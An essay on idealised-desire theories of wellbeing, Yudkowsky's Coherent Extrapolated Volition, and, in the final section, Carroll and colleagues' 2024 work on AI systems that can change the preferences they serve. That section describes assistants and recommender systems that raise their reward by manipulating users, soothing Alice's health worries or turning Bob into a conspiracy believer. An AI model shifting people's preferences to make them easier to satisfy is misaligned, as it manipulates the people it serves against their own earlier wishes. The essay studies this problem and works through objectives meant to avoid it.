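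In subjects where we can check the answers, such as physics, we prefer simple theories because simplicity helps us find the truth. An idealiser might apply the same standard to ethics and prefer simple principles. Carlsmith asks why simplicity should matter where there is no independent truth to find. He asks the same about empathy, vivid imagination, freedom from bias and calmness.

*The "Moral Uncertainty" Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated*, an essay that builds on Carlsmith's, shows how many such decisions a designer would face.

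The essay imagines someone reflecting in a mansion by a lake, with a superintelligent adviser and unlimited time. If she is alone, loneliness may distort her thinking, and if she has company, her friends' values may sway her. The outside world is paused while she reflects, so she meets no urgent suffering and may be less likely to commit herself to relieving it. The designer has to make these choices before the reflection starts. The essay concludes, uncomfortably for people who want to leave their values open until then, that if they can trust their judgement about how to set up the mansion, they can arguably also trust some of their present convictions about what matters.

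### Asking the person as she is

A subjectivist's natural answer to the question about the cool hour is that Leila should decide when she is calm because that is how she wants to decide. Her own attitudes would then determine the procedure, and nobody would have to claim that it was best for everyone.

People can be as torn about procedures as about careers. Leila may trust long solitary thought on some days and her friends' advice on others. She can't settle this by using the best procedure, just as a committee that disagrees about voting rules can't settle the matter by voting under the best rule. A defender of idealisation might say that Leila is already committed, deep down, to one way of working out her values, and that idealisation merely carries it out. Carlsmith doubts that most people have such a plan. A person would do something in each possible situation, but what he would do may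 depend on the weather or on what he had for breakfast. To find a single plan in these choices, we would have to decide which were mistakes.

Even a definite preference about procedures needs some claim to authority. Harriet's wish to be rid of her sadism is one more desire, as Watson said of second-order desires in general. Carlsmith extends the point to consistency. Giovanni may want his views to be consistent, but he also wants to keep buying suits. An idealiser who makes consistency a fixed requirement lets that desire eliminate others instead of weighing it against them. Carlsmith thinks there is more to say for consistency but doesn't say it in the essay.

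If Leila's present attitudes fix the procedure, she also can't be wrong about it. Suppose she believes in following simple principles wherever they lead, and then finds that they would require her to stop favouring her own children. She might conclude that she had relied too much on simple principles. This seems reasonable, but it makes little sense if the method she favours today defines what she values. Other people would choose to lock in their present beliefs before they had learned much. If we object that they wouldn't choose this if they were better informed, we are consulting their idealised attitudes rather than their present ones.

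### Asking the person she would become

The right procedure might be the one that Leila would choose if she were idealised, but we would first have to say how to idealise her. Answering "in the way she would choose if idealised" would be circular.

An idealiser could break the circle by accepting any procedure that people approve of once they have been through it, but Carlsmith concludes that "self-ratification is too cheap". The egoist novel easily passes this test, because its readers are glad that they read it. Someone who brainwashed you into caring only about paperclips could probably make you grateful for it too. Approval of this kind shows that a procedure's results fit together, but so do the results of an addict's injections when the second makes him glad he had the first.

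We could add independent checks to the procedure. Carlsmith imagines ten copies of a person thinking for a thousand years, and taking no step that another ten copies would reject after a thousand years of considering it. He then wonders why not a hundred copies, or a billion years, or another layer of supervisors. In practice we stop checking when more checking would take too much time or effort. But this procedure is meant to define what is valuable for the person, and wherever the idealiser stops it, a longer procedure might have found a mistake.

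A similar worry arises for constructivism, roughly the view that a suitable procedure makes an answer correct rather than merely discovering it. *Can there be a global, interesting, coherent constructivism about practical reason?* gives grounds for suspecting that no coherent and interesting version could cover all of practical reason. A group choosing fair rules for sharing water can defend its procedure by citing other values, such as equality, but someone who thinks that all reasons come from a procedure has no independent reasons with which to defend it.

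A commenter on Carlsmith's essay suggests proceeding in small steps. Leila could hand the decision to a version of herself who was rested and out of danger, and that version could choose the next modest improvement. This blocks a sudden conversion to valuing paperclips, because Leila would refuse it at the start. Carlsmith agrees that deferring to such a process would be reasonable. But the commenter accepts that even the simplest steps involve value judgements, since an early change can shift the balance between a person's conflicting desires. Small steps can also lead a long way. An altruist might approve of each slightly more selfish book in a series and end up as selfish as the novel would have made her.

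### Would the idealised selves agree?

The choice of procedure would not matter much if every reasonable procedure led to the same desires, which Carlsmith allows might happen. But somebody would still have to decide which procedures were reasonable, because brainwashing can produce almost any desire.

Simulations give limited support to the hope that reflection will lead people to converge. Freivogel (2023), in *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?*, used a formal model and found that reflective equilibrium increased agreement without producing a unique result. Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023), in *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, built a model in which every individual was certain to reach an equilibrium. Even with many constraints on how individuals deliberated, getting the community to converge on a small number of equilibria was surprisingly difficult.

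Communities are only a rough guide to one person's possible selves, because those selves all start from the same desires. They may still diverge, though. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, which is about agreement between people, gives the example of two walkers who leave the same spot in slightly different directions. They are still close after ten metres, but can be far apart after a hundred miles. Galaxy Joe has reflected far more than someone who has spent a few evenings reading philosophy, so his possible versions could differ more.

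Forethought also presents subjectivists with a dilemma. An objectively correct way to idealise people might lead them to agree on values, but a subjectivist who distrusts objective values has little reason to accept one. If people idealise themselves in whatever way they prefer, they can differ over how much weight to give intuitions and how far reflection should move them from their initial views. Even two people who came to value only pleasure might disagree about which experiences were best, including experiences nobody has yet had.

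Idealised selves might also agree for a bad reason. Carlsmith imagines an idea so gripping that it takes over every version of him as he becomes fully informed. His idealised selves would then all want the same thing, and a subjectivist would find it hard to explain what had gone wrong.

Another reply is to tolerate some vagueness. *The “Moral Uncertainty” Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated* calls a person's values under-defined if her beliefs and psychology don't determine a unique set of values. It compares morality to athletic fitness, which a marathon runner and a sprinter can both pursue without either being mistaken about what fitness is. Under-defined values are harmless if they make no difference to what a person does, or if she understands the situation and accepts it. They are a problem if she holds back from forming convictions because she expects reflection to reveal her values, and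 would have acted differently had she known there might be no definite values to reveal.

Carlsmith can say more than this without choosing a single procedure. He thinks that none of his remotely plausible idealised selves would want to devote his resources to eating bricks or torturing cats, so doing so would be a mistake for him whichever of those selves we consult. This is the most convincing of the replies, and it fits Freivogel's finding that reflection can increase agreement without making it complete. But we still have to decide which selves are plausible, since brainwashing could produce a self who wants to eat bricks. A fairly rough standard is enough to exclude that self. Helping Leila would require a much finer one, because a plausible version of her could choose either career.

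### Choosing without a standard

Carlsmith comes to treat idealised selves as possible advisers, who have authority over a person only if she gives it to them. Suppose she should do whatever she would do with full information. Once she is fully informed, following this rule means doing whatever she would do in exactly her situation, so she can't learn anything from it until she decides. He concludes that subjectivism needs choices that create a standard, which brings it closer to existentialism than many of its defenders admit.

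A friend of Carlsmith's was distressed that his own idealised self might turn out to be like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. Carlsmith replied that the friend could reject that self, even if all the procedures led to it. But a person who chooses what to value without any standard may seem to be choosing arbitrarily. Carlsmith expects such choices to differ from picking between two identical bales of hay, because the person isn't indifferent, but he admits he hasn't worked out the details.

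One commenter points out that a person's choice of advisers depends on the life she has had, which shapes which selves she can imagine and which of them impress her. The willing addict can reject his sober self as freely as the friend can reject Voldemort. If we think the addict's choice shouldn't count, we need an objection to how he came to make it.

### Leila's choice under six tests

Suppose Leila now prefers engineering to nursing, but would rate nursing more highly as a nurse than she would rate engineering as an engineer. Suppose also that she would end up preferring whichever of the two she read about first, and that she now wants to remain someone who would choose engineering.

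| Test | Career it favours | What someone had to choose in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Actual desires | Engineering | To use today's desires, without correcting them |
| Full information, engineering first | Engineering | The facts, how to present them, and this order |
| Full information, nursing first | Nursing | The same facts and presentation, in the opposite order |
| Present endorsement | Engineering | To give priority to her wishes about what sort of person to be, as they stand today |
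| Endorsement by the resulting self | Either | To accept a process because its product approves of it, and which process to run |
| Her self at fifty | Nursing | The date, and a common scale for the nurse's and the engineer's ratings |

Endorsement by the resulting self can support either career, because each order of reading can produce a Leila who approves of that order. If she has come to love nursing, she will probably think that starting with nursing helped her see its value, and she can say the same about starting with engineering if she has come to love that instead. The test at fifty has a different problem. Who Leila is at fifty depends on which career she chooses, so we have to compare a nurse who is very happy with nursing and an engineer who is moderately happy with engineering.

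Counting the rows won't settle the question, since anyone could change the totals by adding another order of reading or another birthday. But some choices in the last column are easier to defend than others. A subjectivist can defend giving Leila accurate facts by saying that Leila should know what she is choosing, but has no comparable defence for putting the facts about nursing first.

### Dates and induced desires

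If the rule is to consult Leila at fifty, readers can at least see which of Leila's desires will count and object to the choice of age. Nobody has to judge whether her desires changed for good reasons or describe an ideal state of mind.

Other people can exploit a rule that accepts a person's later desires however they were formed. Such a rule favours whoever has the most control over what she becomes. Suppose a hospital is short of nurses and can give Leila a treatment that will make her adore nursing for the rest of her life. At fifty she will be delighted with nursing, so by this rule she should become a nurse. An engineering firm with a stronger treatment could change the result to engineering. Using her desires at sixty instead would only give the hospital and the firm more time to influence her.

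An idealiser can refuse to count the love of nursing that the treatment produces, because the treatment teaches Leila nothing about nursing. But a year on the wards would change her through habit and her colleagues' praise as well as through what she learned about the work. If the idealiser accepts only the effects of learning, she has to separate them from the other effects, and may have to discard much of what makes people love their jobs. She could reject any influence that would have worked for any career, but this might exclude habit, which could have made Leila fond of accountancy too. Or she could ask whether Leila consented to the change, but Leila might agree to the treatment because she wants to enjoy a secure job, and refuse the year on the wards because she fears it would change her. These rules differ on which changes are legitimate, and we can't use the facts about nursing to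 choose between them.

Without such a rule, other people can also exploit an idealising procedure. *The “Moral Uncertainty” Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated* warns that attackers might simulate someone's reflection to learn how to influence its outcome. A person could also go astray without an attacker. She might ask her adviser for a simulation in which to compare pleasures, then spend centuries there and forget many of her ideals. A designer who pulls her out after a week has decided that her growing love of the simulation is misleading her rather than showing her something worth valuing.

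Illness can make a person's later values differ from her earlier ones without anyone manipulating her. *Remaining True to Ourselves* (Franklin-Hall 2024) discusses people in the later stages of dementia who lose their grip on things that used to be important to them. A woman who was a vegetarian for fifty years, for example, might now ask for the ham on another resident's plate. A rule that follows her latest desires would give her the ham. An idealiser might ask what she would want if she could understand and remember the relevant facts, but restoring those abilities might also restore her old convictions. The idealiser would then be treating her new desire as part of her illness, which may be right if she has forgotten that ham is meat but is harder to defend if she knows and no longer minds.

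## Which desires does coherent extrapolated volition extrapolate?

An AI that acts on people's idealised desires needs a procedure detailed enough for a machine to run. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (CEV), Yudkowsky (2004) proposed one for a very powerful AI. The AI would work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wish they were, and had developed further together. It would then act only where those wishes agreed.

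Yudkowsky preferred a procedure to a list of approved values because he didn't trust programmers, including himself, to write the list. If he wrote down ten inalienable rights, he expected to get at least three wrong. He meant CEV only as a starting point, which people's extrapolated wishes could replace. He warned that he might abandon the idea within a year, but he later helped edit Arbital's online reference article *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, which still recommends it. The recommendation is only for builders who are extremely confident that they can make a superintelligence pursue such a complicated goal, and not for a first attempt.

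### Fred and the diamond

Yudkowsky explains extrapolation with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, although the diamond is in box B. Fred's decision is to take box A, but his "volition", in Yudkowsky's sense, is for box B. Yudkowsky gives four explanations of why giving Fred box A wouldn't help him: Fred would be happier with box B; he would later wish he had chosen it; he wanted the diamond, and asked for box A only because he guessed the diamond was there; and he would have asked for box B if he had known the facts.

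Each explanation suggests a different view of what counts: Fred's happiness, his later preferences, his actual intrinsic desires, or his informed desires. All four favour box B, so the example gives us no reason to choose among them. They have different implications for the two injections that make Parfit's addict crave a drug and feel delighted to crave it. He will be glad afterwards that he had them, but he doesn't want them now, and knowing exactly what they do wouldn't make him want them.

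Yudkowsky uses three measures, which he calls ad hoc, to judge how far to trust an extrapolation:

- Spread is the unpredictability of what someone would want. If there is a 30% chance that you will want a banana tomorrow, your extrapolated volition about the banana has spread.
- Muddle is self-contradiction. You would not want a banana if you got one, but you would complain if you didn't.
- Distance is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to you as you are now. At short distance you would readily agree with it, at medium distance you would need long education and argument, and at long distance you would find it incomprehensible.

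Nadia has a lot of spread, because she would become a nun or a surgeon depending on which memoir she read first. The farm worker has the opposite of muddle, because she would approve of wherever she lived. Yudkowsky has no name for this pattern, although it gives an adviser just as little guidance. When spread and muddle are too high, he wants the AI to leave the question open, call a programmer or shut down, and never to guess.

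### What each change to the person selects

Adding knowledge is the easiest change to defend. It changes Fred's choice from box A to box B, just as it stops Williams's gin drinker from drinking petrol. The Arbital article extends the added knowledge to everything the AI knows, which again raises the questions of how to present so many facts and in what order.

Thinking faster also has an easy case, in which more thought improves only your choice of means. You plan to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks, but after another week of thought you would see how to do it with three ropes and a teddy bear. You would still want the banana. But a week spent thinking about whether to have children could change what you want for its own sake. Yudkowsky also extends "faster" to include thinking smarter, with more neurons if necessary. Anyone who thought that much better might be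 as strange to us as galaxy Joe, and Yudkowsky accepts that distance grows as the result becomes harder to understand.

To show what it means to become more like the person one wishes to be, he imagines that Fred decides to murder Steve and says he is doing it to protect other people. The AI looks inside Fred's mind and finds four things:

1. Fred believes that hatred is never a good reason to kill.
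2. He hopes to become someone who hates nobody, and this hope would grow stronger over the years, even after he dropped the myths that now go with it.
3. He really wants to kill Steve out of hatred, and his stated reason is a rationalisation.
4. If the AI extrapolates a Fred with less hatred, that Fred is horrified by the plan.

Yudkowsky therefore leaves the murder out of Fred's volition. He relies on a second-order desire, on what a later Fred would want, and on where the desire came from. All three support leaving it out because of how he describes Fred. Fred might instead pity Steve, but believe that a man must kill anyone who insults him and hope to become hard enough to do it. This hope would also deepen with age, and a Fred with less pity would be ashamed of having hesitated. The same steps would remove his pity, as endorsement removed Vera's wish to warn her colleague.

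Yudkowsky could reply that Fred would give up his code of honour if he knew more. He refuses to extrapolate compassion and leave out hatred. A programmer who judges compassion to be better does so with a human mind, he says, so the procedure should extrapolate the ability to make such judgements. He thinks most people wish to be better, but admits that his only evidence is intuition, which he calls worthless. In the Arbital article, the corresponding change is greater self-knowledge and, to some degree, self-control. The article concedes that this raises the question of which parts of a person should control the others.

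Yudkowsky gives two reasons for having people grow up together in the extrapolation. People influence one another, so a model of someone deciding alone in a padded cell would be inaccurate. He also wants to include the social forces that contribute to "niceness", and expects the procedure to ignore some other influences, such as the most appealing trash television. The first reason doesn't favour any particular desire, but the second favours company because it tends to make people kinder, although Huck Finn's neighbours show that it doesn't always. If the extrapolated people themselves choose which influences to leave out, the selection depends on what they endorse, but a programmer still has to decide first who grows up with whom.

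### Acting only where wishes agree

Yudkowsky defines coherence as strong agreement among many people whose wishes are clear and predictable, without strong opposition. It differs from a majority vote because a strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity might counter a weak, muddled one held by 60%.

He also gives an extrapolated desire more weight as a reason to prevent something than as a reason to bring something about. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our unimaginably distant future selves will place a huge value on cheesecake, for reasons we can't understand. He thinks this may be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but probably a good reason to stop people destroying the cheesecakes we have. This is sensible caution when the extrapolation may be wrong, although it favours people who want to stop things over people who want to start them.

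Within two days of drafting these rules, Yudkowsky decided against including them in the starting procedure. He came to see them as rules for a good society to live in, which people might adopt later, and he worried that a starting procedure that required compromise would be very hard to change. He still wanted to act on coherent wishes.

Yudkowsky expected coherent extrapolated volition to favour kindness without anyone having to single it out. When two peoples hate each other, their wishes cancel out, whereas the wishes of people like Gandhi and Martin Luther King, who loved everyone, add up. But hatreds also add up if most people direct them at the same small minority. The minority's opposition would then have to be strong and clear enough to block what the majority wants.

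If people's extrapolated wishes conflict, the AI should do nothing. In the Arbital article's example, people all want to avoid being turned into paperclips but disagree about pizza toppings, so the AI would prevent the paperclip outcome and not interfere with the toppings. Inaction is easy to accept for pizza, but it can also leave a harmful practice in place. If extrapolated humanity were evenly and firmly divided over keeping chimpanzees in cages, the AI would not free them.

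### Which question comes first?

Yudkowsky also wants the procedure to consider only the desires that people want it to consider. The AI would determine whether Fred wants a desire considered before working out what his extrapolated volition favours.

We then need to know which version of Fred to ask. Yudkowsky points out that it would be circular to ask how you would define "flongy", a word he made up, if you were flongier. But he says you can ask how you would define wisdom if you knew more and thought faster, then ask that wiser self how it would define wisdom, and so on, keeping track of how far each self is from the original. The extrapolation therefore has to start from the person as they are now.

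This avoids the circularity that Carlsmith found in asking an idealised self how to idealise, but the result can depend on the order of the steps. Suppose Fred loves dancing but is ashamed of it because he believes that his ancestors forbade it. He leaves dancing out if he sorts his desires first, but he may keep it if he first learns that his ancestors never forbade it.

Yudkowsky would let designers try two orders and look for the one that makes people's wishes cohere. He doesn't regard this as gerrymandering, provided the designers search only a little and only for coherence. He would also allow a project about three attempts at a starting procedure, which he calculates would give the programmers log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits, of influence over the future. That figure measures how many options they had, not how much depends on the choice. A single bit could decide whether the future world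 allows Fred to dance, if the two orders give different results. Yudkowsky doesn't deny this kind of influence, and writes that "the decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision."

### Whose wishes enter

The procedure starts with everyone alive at the time, including infants and people with Alzheimer's disease. Yudkowsky considered extrapolating each person separately and giving everyone their own wish, but rejected this as a starting point. He argued that a collective procedure could later let individuals go their own way, but separate individuals could never jointly rewrite the rules for how they interact.

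He also worried about infants. Nothing in the mind of a six-month-old aims at becoming an adult, so an AI that extrapolated only the infant's own wishes might produce a very clever mind that never became recognisably human. He expected most people's extrapolated wishes to prevent this. In that case, what adults want for the child would override the result of extrapolating the child's own desires. Most of us would approve, but subjectivists who ground a person's good in that person's own desires would have to explain why.

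The Arbital article explains why the procedure starts from living people and leaves out animals, aliens and the dead. It argues that animals might have strange and terrible preferences once extrapolated, and that if people ought to care about animals, people's extrapolated wishes should reflect this. The article acknowledges that similar arguments could justify including only the people who built the AI. It defends including all living people on grounds of politics and fairness, since they can object to being ignored and counting them equally is an obvious arrangement for rivals to settle on. A commenter doubts that it is so obvious, because a rich person might propose weighting people by their present influence, and a parent of many children might want to include future generations.

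The LessWrong post *Two questions about CEV that worry me* asks how Yudkowsky could sincerely want an AI to fulfil anything but his own present volition. If that volition includes a wish to treat humanity well, the AI could work out the details by studying him alone.

Yudkowsky imagines terrorist programmers who are careful enough to fear their own mistakes. They ask what advice they would give an atheist building a superintelligence. Telling him to follow their scripture would be useless, because he would refuse. The best advice he might accept is to extrapolate everyone's volition, including his own, so the programmers should follow that advice too. This is a good argument for a fair procedure among people who distrust one another, but it doesn't show that extrapolated desires reveal what is good for any of them.

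A fair procedure may still have an appalling result. Yudkowsky accepted in 2004 that 80% of people might, after extrapolation, be selfish enough to permit the torture of artificial minds. He refused to alter the procedure to rule this out, because he thought a designer who adjusts CEV until it gives the right answer might as well abandon it. At most, he would let a single "Last Judge" review the outcome and approve or stop it.

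The Arbital article contains a more elaborate safeguard. The AI extrapolates everyone, then checks whether the project's contributors, as extrapolated, would approve the result as a whole. If they would reject it, the AI extrapolates everyone again without the parts of people that would show no concern for others if they had unchecked power. It then repeats the check, and shuts down if the contributors would reject the new result too. The justification is that people who would act without regard for others can't complain if others leave them out. That is a reasonable principle of fairness, but the safeguard still excludes desires by their content, as Harsanyi did when he excluded malice. It also gives the contributors a veto that nobody else has.

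### A glass of bleach

*Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* compares CEV with philosophers' accounts of idealised desires. Luke Muehlhauser wrote it with Chris Williamson, whose name on the forum is crazy88. They start with someone who wants to drink from a glass that she thinks contains water, when it really contains bleach. A comment under their article explains how an AI could help her:

1. The AI watches her and builds a model that accurately predicts her decisions. The model predicts that she will drink from the glass.
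2. It separates what she wants for its own sake from what she believes about the world. She wants to quench her thirst safely, and she believes the glass contains water.
3. It replaces her beliefs with its own, which are more accurate. The model now includes the fact that the glass contains bleach.
4. It runs the model again. With the same ends and the new beliefs, the model chooses water from the tap.

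The commenter compares this to writing a chess program. Telling the program to make "good moves" doesn't help, because the program can't check whether a move is good. A precise definition of a winning position gives the programmer a standard for good moves, even if no computer is fast enough to apply it perfectly. CEV is supposed to give a similar standard for helping people.

Loynd (2007) objected to the second step because most human goals contain layers of belief. If we keep removing the beliefs, he argued, we are left with biological drives that we share with animals, and we lose what we value in one another. When someone we love dies, we don't grieve for a combination of drives that an identical twin might still have. The designer must therefore decide which beliefs to replace and which to leave as part of the person.

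Suppose Ruth gives a tenth of her income to her church because she thinks God wants her to, and the AI is confident that there is no God. If her wish to give rests on the belief that God wants it, the AI removes the belief, and the wish may disappear. If serving God is one of her ends, the AI keeps that end but can't find any way to achieve it. The designer could also look for a deeper end, such as gratitude or belonging, which the church serves well whether or not God exists. Ruth may never have distinguished these, so the AI may not be able to tell from her past choices which description is right.

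One respondent to Loynd accepted that some people's values may be too entangled with false beliefs for an AI to recover, but thought that some of his own were independent of his beliefs. This seems right about the wish to avoid drinking bleach. Another suggested that the division between beliefs and ends would come from the method of extrapolation rather than from the person. That makes the line easier to draw, but it lets the method's designer decide what Ruth's ends are.

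Even a clear set of ends may not settle how an AI should help someone. In an example from the Arbital article, someone prefers onions to pineapple on pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. An AI could give her whichever topping she would pick from all three, or the one she would enjoy most. It could let her choose and only make sure that the pizza isn't poisonous. Or it could do what she would ask for once she understood that her preferences were circular, provided her answer didn't depend on how someone explained this to her. Each would be a sensible way to help, but they variously count her choice, her pleasure or her informed request.

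### Defining value and estimating it

Muehlhauser and Williamson distinguish CEV from the accounts that Rosati called ideal-adviser theories. These theories are meant to define what is valuable for a person, so a single clear counterexample can refute one. Personal CEV, which extrapolates one person's volition, is meant to help an AI estimate what that person values with reasonable accuracy, so it can be useful even if it is sometimes wrong.

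The distinction would also give CEV an easy answer to Enoch. If there were already a fact about what the person values, improving an extrapolation would make it more accurate, just as charging a watch's battery helps it keep time. But someone would have to say what that fact is, if it isn't what the extrapolation produces. The Arbital article makes this harder because it also endorses a theory on which "What is right?" means, roughly, what an idealised version of the speaker would want. On that theory, extrapolation defines the answer, and a computer only estimates the result. Small errors in the estimate are forgivable, but when two equally good extrapolations disagree, as Nadia's do, more accurate computing won't tell us which one to estimate.

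The editors compare CEV to a procedure that two physicists could accept while disagreeing about the mass of the electron. Neither would let the other program his preferred figure into an AI, but both could agree that the AI should measure the mass by experiment. The comparison helps to explain why rivals might accept CEV before they know the result. It is less convincing as a reason to trust the result, because the electron's mass doesn't depend on which experiment the physicists choose, whereas the result of CEV may depend on how desires are extrapolated.

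Muehlhauser and Williamson think that an AI that extrapolates a single informed self faces Sobel's objections about changing views, amnesia and being better off dead. They therefore suggest simulating many versions of a person, extrapolated from different starting times and along different paths of development. Some of these versions sit in a parliament, where they vote and trade favours. A self who cares deeply about music and little about where she lives could give up her vote on where to live to get her way on music. The parliament gives the AI a way to combine conflicting advice, and nobody needs amnesia, because each member lives only one life. They are less sure that the parliament answers the objection about being better off dead. Each member may also misjudge how good her own life is, because she has not lived the others.

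They also worry about which possible selves get a seat in the parliament. If most of the lives a person could lead would drive her insane, most members of a randomly chosen parliament would be insane. Excluding them would require someone to decide which unusual outlooks count as insanity. The same problem arises for Leila if a hospital can make her adore nursing. If every version of Leila that could develop gets a seat, the hospital can add members. To exclude the selves the hospital created, the designer has to explain what was wrong with how they developed.

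One commenter pointed out that few people accept a parliament as the final answer to conflicts between different people's interests, and asked why it should be acceptable within one person. Another feared that the simulated selves would serve their own interests. They might prolong the debate to stay in existence, or vote for whatever would make the actual person most resemble them.

The rules for bargaining matter as well. In the philosopher Nick Bostrom's original version of the parliament, the members negotiate knowing what will happen if they fail to agree: each has an equal chance of becoming dictator. Thomas Cederborg noticed that this gives enormous power to anyone who wants to harm the rest, as a 2023 note in the Arbital article explains. Suppose 1% of the members would create a hell for everyone else, and that hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. If heaven is worth 1, hell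 is worth −100 and nothing at all is worth 0, failing to agree is worth

0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01

to each of the other members. They would do better to accept nothing and give the malicious 1% all the resources in return for a promise not to create hell. Yudkowsky agreed that this was more than enough reason to reject that starting point for negotiations. Choosing a different one wouldn't change anyone's desires, but it would change which of them prevailed.

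### Heroin and the present self

The parliament's designers also have to decide how to treat an addicted self. In his reply to Sobel under the article, Yudkowsky refused to count a foreseeable craving for heroin as a reason to supply the drug, and instead judged future experiences by his present values.

He was rejecting what he calls "direct empathy" with future selves, which would give him a present reason as strong as each of their impulses. His proposal lets him care whether his older self gets to read the books he will love by then, without caring whether an addicted self gets heroin. He thus explicitly rejects a future-self criterion and counts future desires only as far as the present self wants them to count, much as most subjectivists who discuss prudence do.

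The theory of value in the Arbital article also supports this. On that theory, what a speaker means by "right" at a given time stays fixed, even if someone later changes her brain. If a drug made everyone want to murder, murder wouldn't become right in our present sense of the word. The editors also reject the idea of asking what civilisation will think in a thousand years, partly because people trying to modify their brains might by then have accidentally put themselves into permanent bliss.

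Yudkowsky's original proposal gave considerable weight to what people's later selves would want. To find out what you would want, he suggested giving you new knowledge, a year to think and fifty years to grow up, and then looking at your opinions. He wanted to extrapolate far enough to learn which ordinary practices would one day horrify us as slavery does now, and gave keeping chimpanzees in cages as a possible example. He wrote that if people will predictably scream at what the AI does, the rules should change before the AI acts. He also doubted that the past should have a veto over the future, since many people in 1800 would have been horrified by America in 2000.

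The two positions are compatible only if we can distinguish what fifty years of growing up does to someone's values from what fifty years of heroin addiction does. The most promising test is in the Arbital article, which counts a change in someone's values as progress if it comes from learning facts, considering more arguments or understanding herself better. Changes caused by addiction come from none of these. Without such a test, it would be hard to answer the other question in *Two questions about CEV that worry me*, which is whether we have any evidence of moral progress except that we approve of our modern values by their own standards. The test works for heroin, but it is hard to apply to growing up, which changes people through habit, affection and tiredness as well as argument.

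Yudkowsky could let the present self decide which of these changes to accept. Fred may want an older and wiser Fred to correct him, and the older Fred's authority would then come from Fred's present values. Someone who wants to keep her present convictions forever doesn't authorise her older self to correct her. An AI could inform her before asking, but if she still refused, it would have to stop either respecting her present values or looking for practices that would later horrify her.

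The protection also depends on when the AI studies the person's values. If it studies Yudkowsky before anyone gives him heroin, he rejects the drug. If it studies him a month after he has become a willing addict, he wants another dose and has no wish to be different that the extrapolation could build on. Someone could therefore get the AI to supply him with heroin by making him a willing addict before it studies him.

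## Which moment's preferences should an AI serve when it can change them?

An AI can itself change a person's preferences before serving them. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, describe Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget that request and order fast food. If the assistant has learned to maximise her future satisfaction, it may have found that soothing her worries about her health works better than encouraging her to eat well. Alice ends up truly satisfied, but the outcome might have horrified her when she first asked for help.

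Designers who train an AI on human preferences usually treat those preferences as fixed, so they never openly decide whether the AI should serve Alice's earlier preferences or her later ones. The way they collect and use her ratings still determines which ones it serves.

### Putting preferences inside the model

Engineers often describe an AI's task as a Markov decision process. At each step the world is in some state, the AI acts, and the world moves to a new state with a certain probability. A reward function gives each step a score, and the AI looks for the policy, or rule for choosing actions, that has the highest expected total score. When the reward function stands for what a person wants, this setup assumes that she keeps wanting the same things.

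Carroll and colleagues remove that assumption. In their model, the person also has a preference state, which the AI's actions can change, and each state has its own reward function. They use the broader term "cognitive state", because beliefs and moods also affect how people rate things. A person in one state can rate what the AI would do when she is in another, so Alice can object now to meals she will later enjoy.

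In another example from Carroll and colleagues, Bob doesn't want an AI to show him conspiracy theories. In his natural state, he rates each step −100 if the AI shows him one and 10 if it does nothing. But seeing the theories turns him into a believer, who rates each step 100 if it shows him more and −100 if it doesn't. The natural Bob wants the AI to stop even if he becomes a believer, and the believer wants it to start again if he ever recovers. No policy is best by both sets of ratings, which Carroll and colleagues call normative ambiguity.

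A single reward function that includes Bob's preference state as a fact about the world would not avoid the problem. The designer would still have to choose a score for the step on which the AI converts him, and the two Bobs score that step at −100 and 100.

### Three evenings of news or clips

A small example shows how much depends on which moment's ratings count. Owen has an app that shows him either news or short clips on each of three evenings. In his initial preference state, he rates an evening of news at 5 and an evening of clips at 1. Watching clips once changes that state from the next evening onwards, so that he rates news at 1 and clips at 9.

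Let r(a, θ) be the rating Owen gives action a when in preference state θ. His state is θ₁ before the first evening, θ₂ before the second, θ₃ before the third and θ₄ after it. If the app shows clips every evening, θ₁ is his initial state and θ₂, θ₃ and θ₄ are all his altered state.

- Real-time reward uses Owen's state on each evening, so the total is r(a₁, θ₁) + r(a₂, θ₂) + r(a₃, θ₃). Clips score 1 + 9 + 9 = 19, and news scores 5 + 5 + 5 = 15.
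- Initial reward uses θ₁ for all three evenings. Clips score 1 + 1 + 1 = 3, and news scores 15.
- Final reward uses θ₄ for all three evenings. Clips score 9 + 9 + 9 = 27. News still scores 15, because Owen's preferences never change if he watches only news.

An app that maximises real-time or final reward will show Owen clips, while one that maximises initial reward will show him news. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, including these three. Some of the others depend on what would happen if the AI did nothing, and the table below treats showing him news as doing nothing.

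| Objective | Ratings that count | News every evening | Clips every evening | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Owen's on each evening | 15 | 19 | Clips |
| Final reward | Owen's after the last evening | 15 | 27 | Clips |
| Initial reward | Owen's before the first evening | 15 | 3 | News |
| Natural shifts reward | Those Owen would have had on each evening if the AI had done nothing | 15 | 3 | News |
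| Constrained real-time reward | Owen's on each evening, but only for policies that leave his preferences as they would have been | 15 | Not allowed | News |
| Myopic reward | Owen's tonight, ignoring later evenings | 5 tonight | 1 tonight | News |
| Privileged reward | Those of one state that the designer picks | 15 (initial) or 3 (altered) | 3 (initial) or 27 (altered) | Depends on the state |
| ParetoUD | Those of every state Owen could reach | 15 and 3 | 3 and 27 | News |

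### Objectives that reward changing the person

Real-time reward seems fair because it lets Owen judge each evening as he lives it, but making him easier to please also raises the total. Clips lose by 1 to 5 over one evening, tie at 10 over two, and win by 19 to 15 over three, and their lead grows by 4 points every evening after that. Carroll and colleagues think that recommender systems come close to using real-time reward when they learn to maximise clicks over time, since each click reflects what the user wants at that moment.

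Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this for models with two preference states, in which the change is certain and irreversible. If the average reward after the change is higher than the best average without it, an AI that maximises real-time reward will bring about the change once it plans far enough ahead.

Planning only one step ahead isn't safe either. In another of their examples, clickbait pleases a user tonight but leaves her disillusioned with the recommendations, so she enjoys them less afterwards. A myopic system ignores this later effect and shows her clickbait, whereas a system that plans further ahead would avoid it. YouTube explored longer planning horizons partly for this reason.

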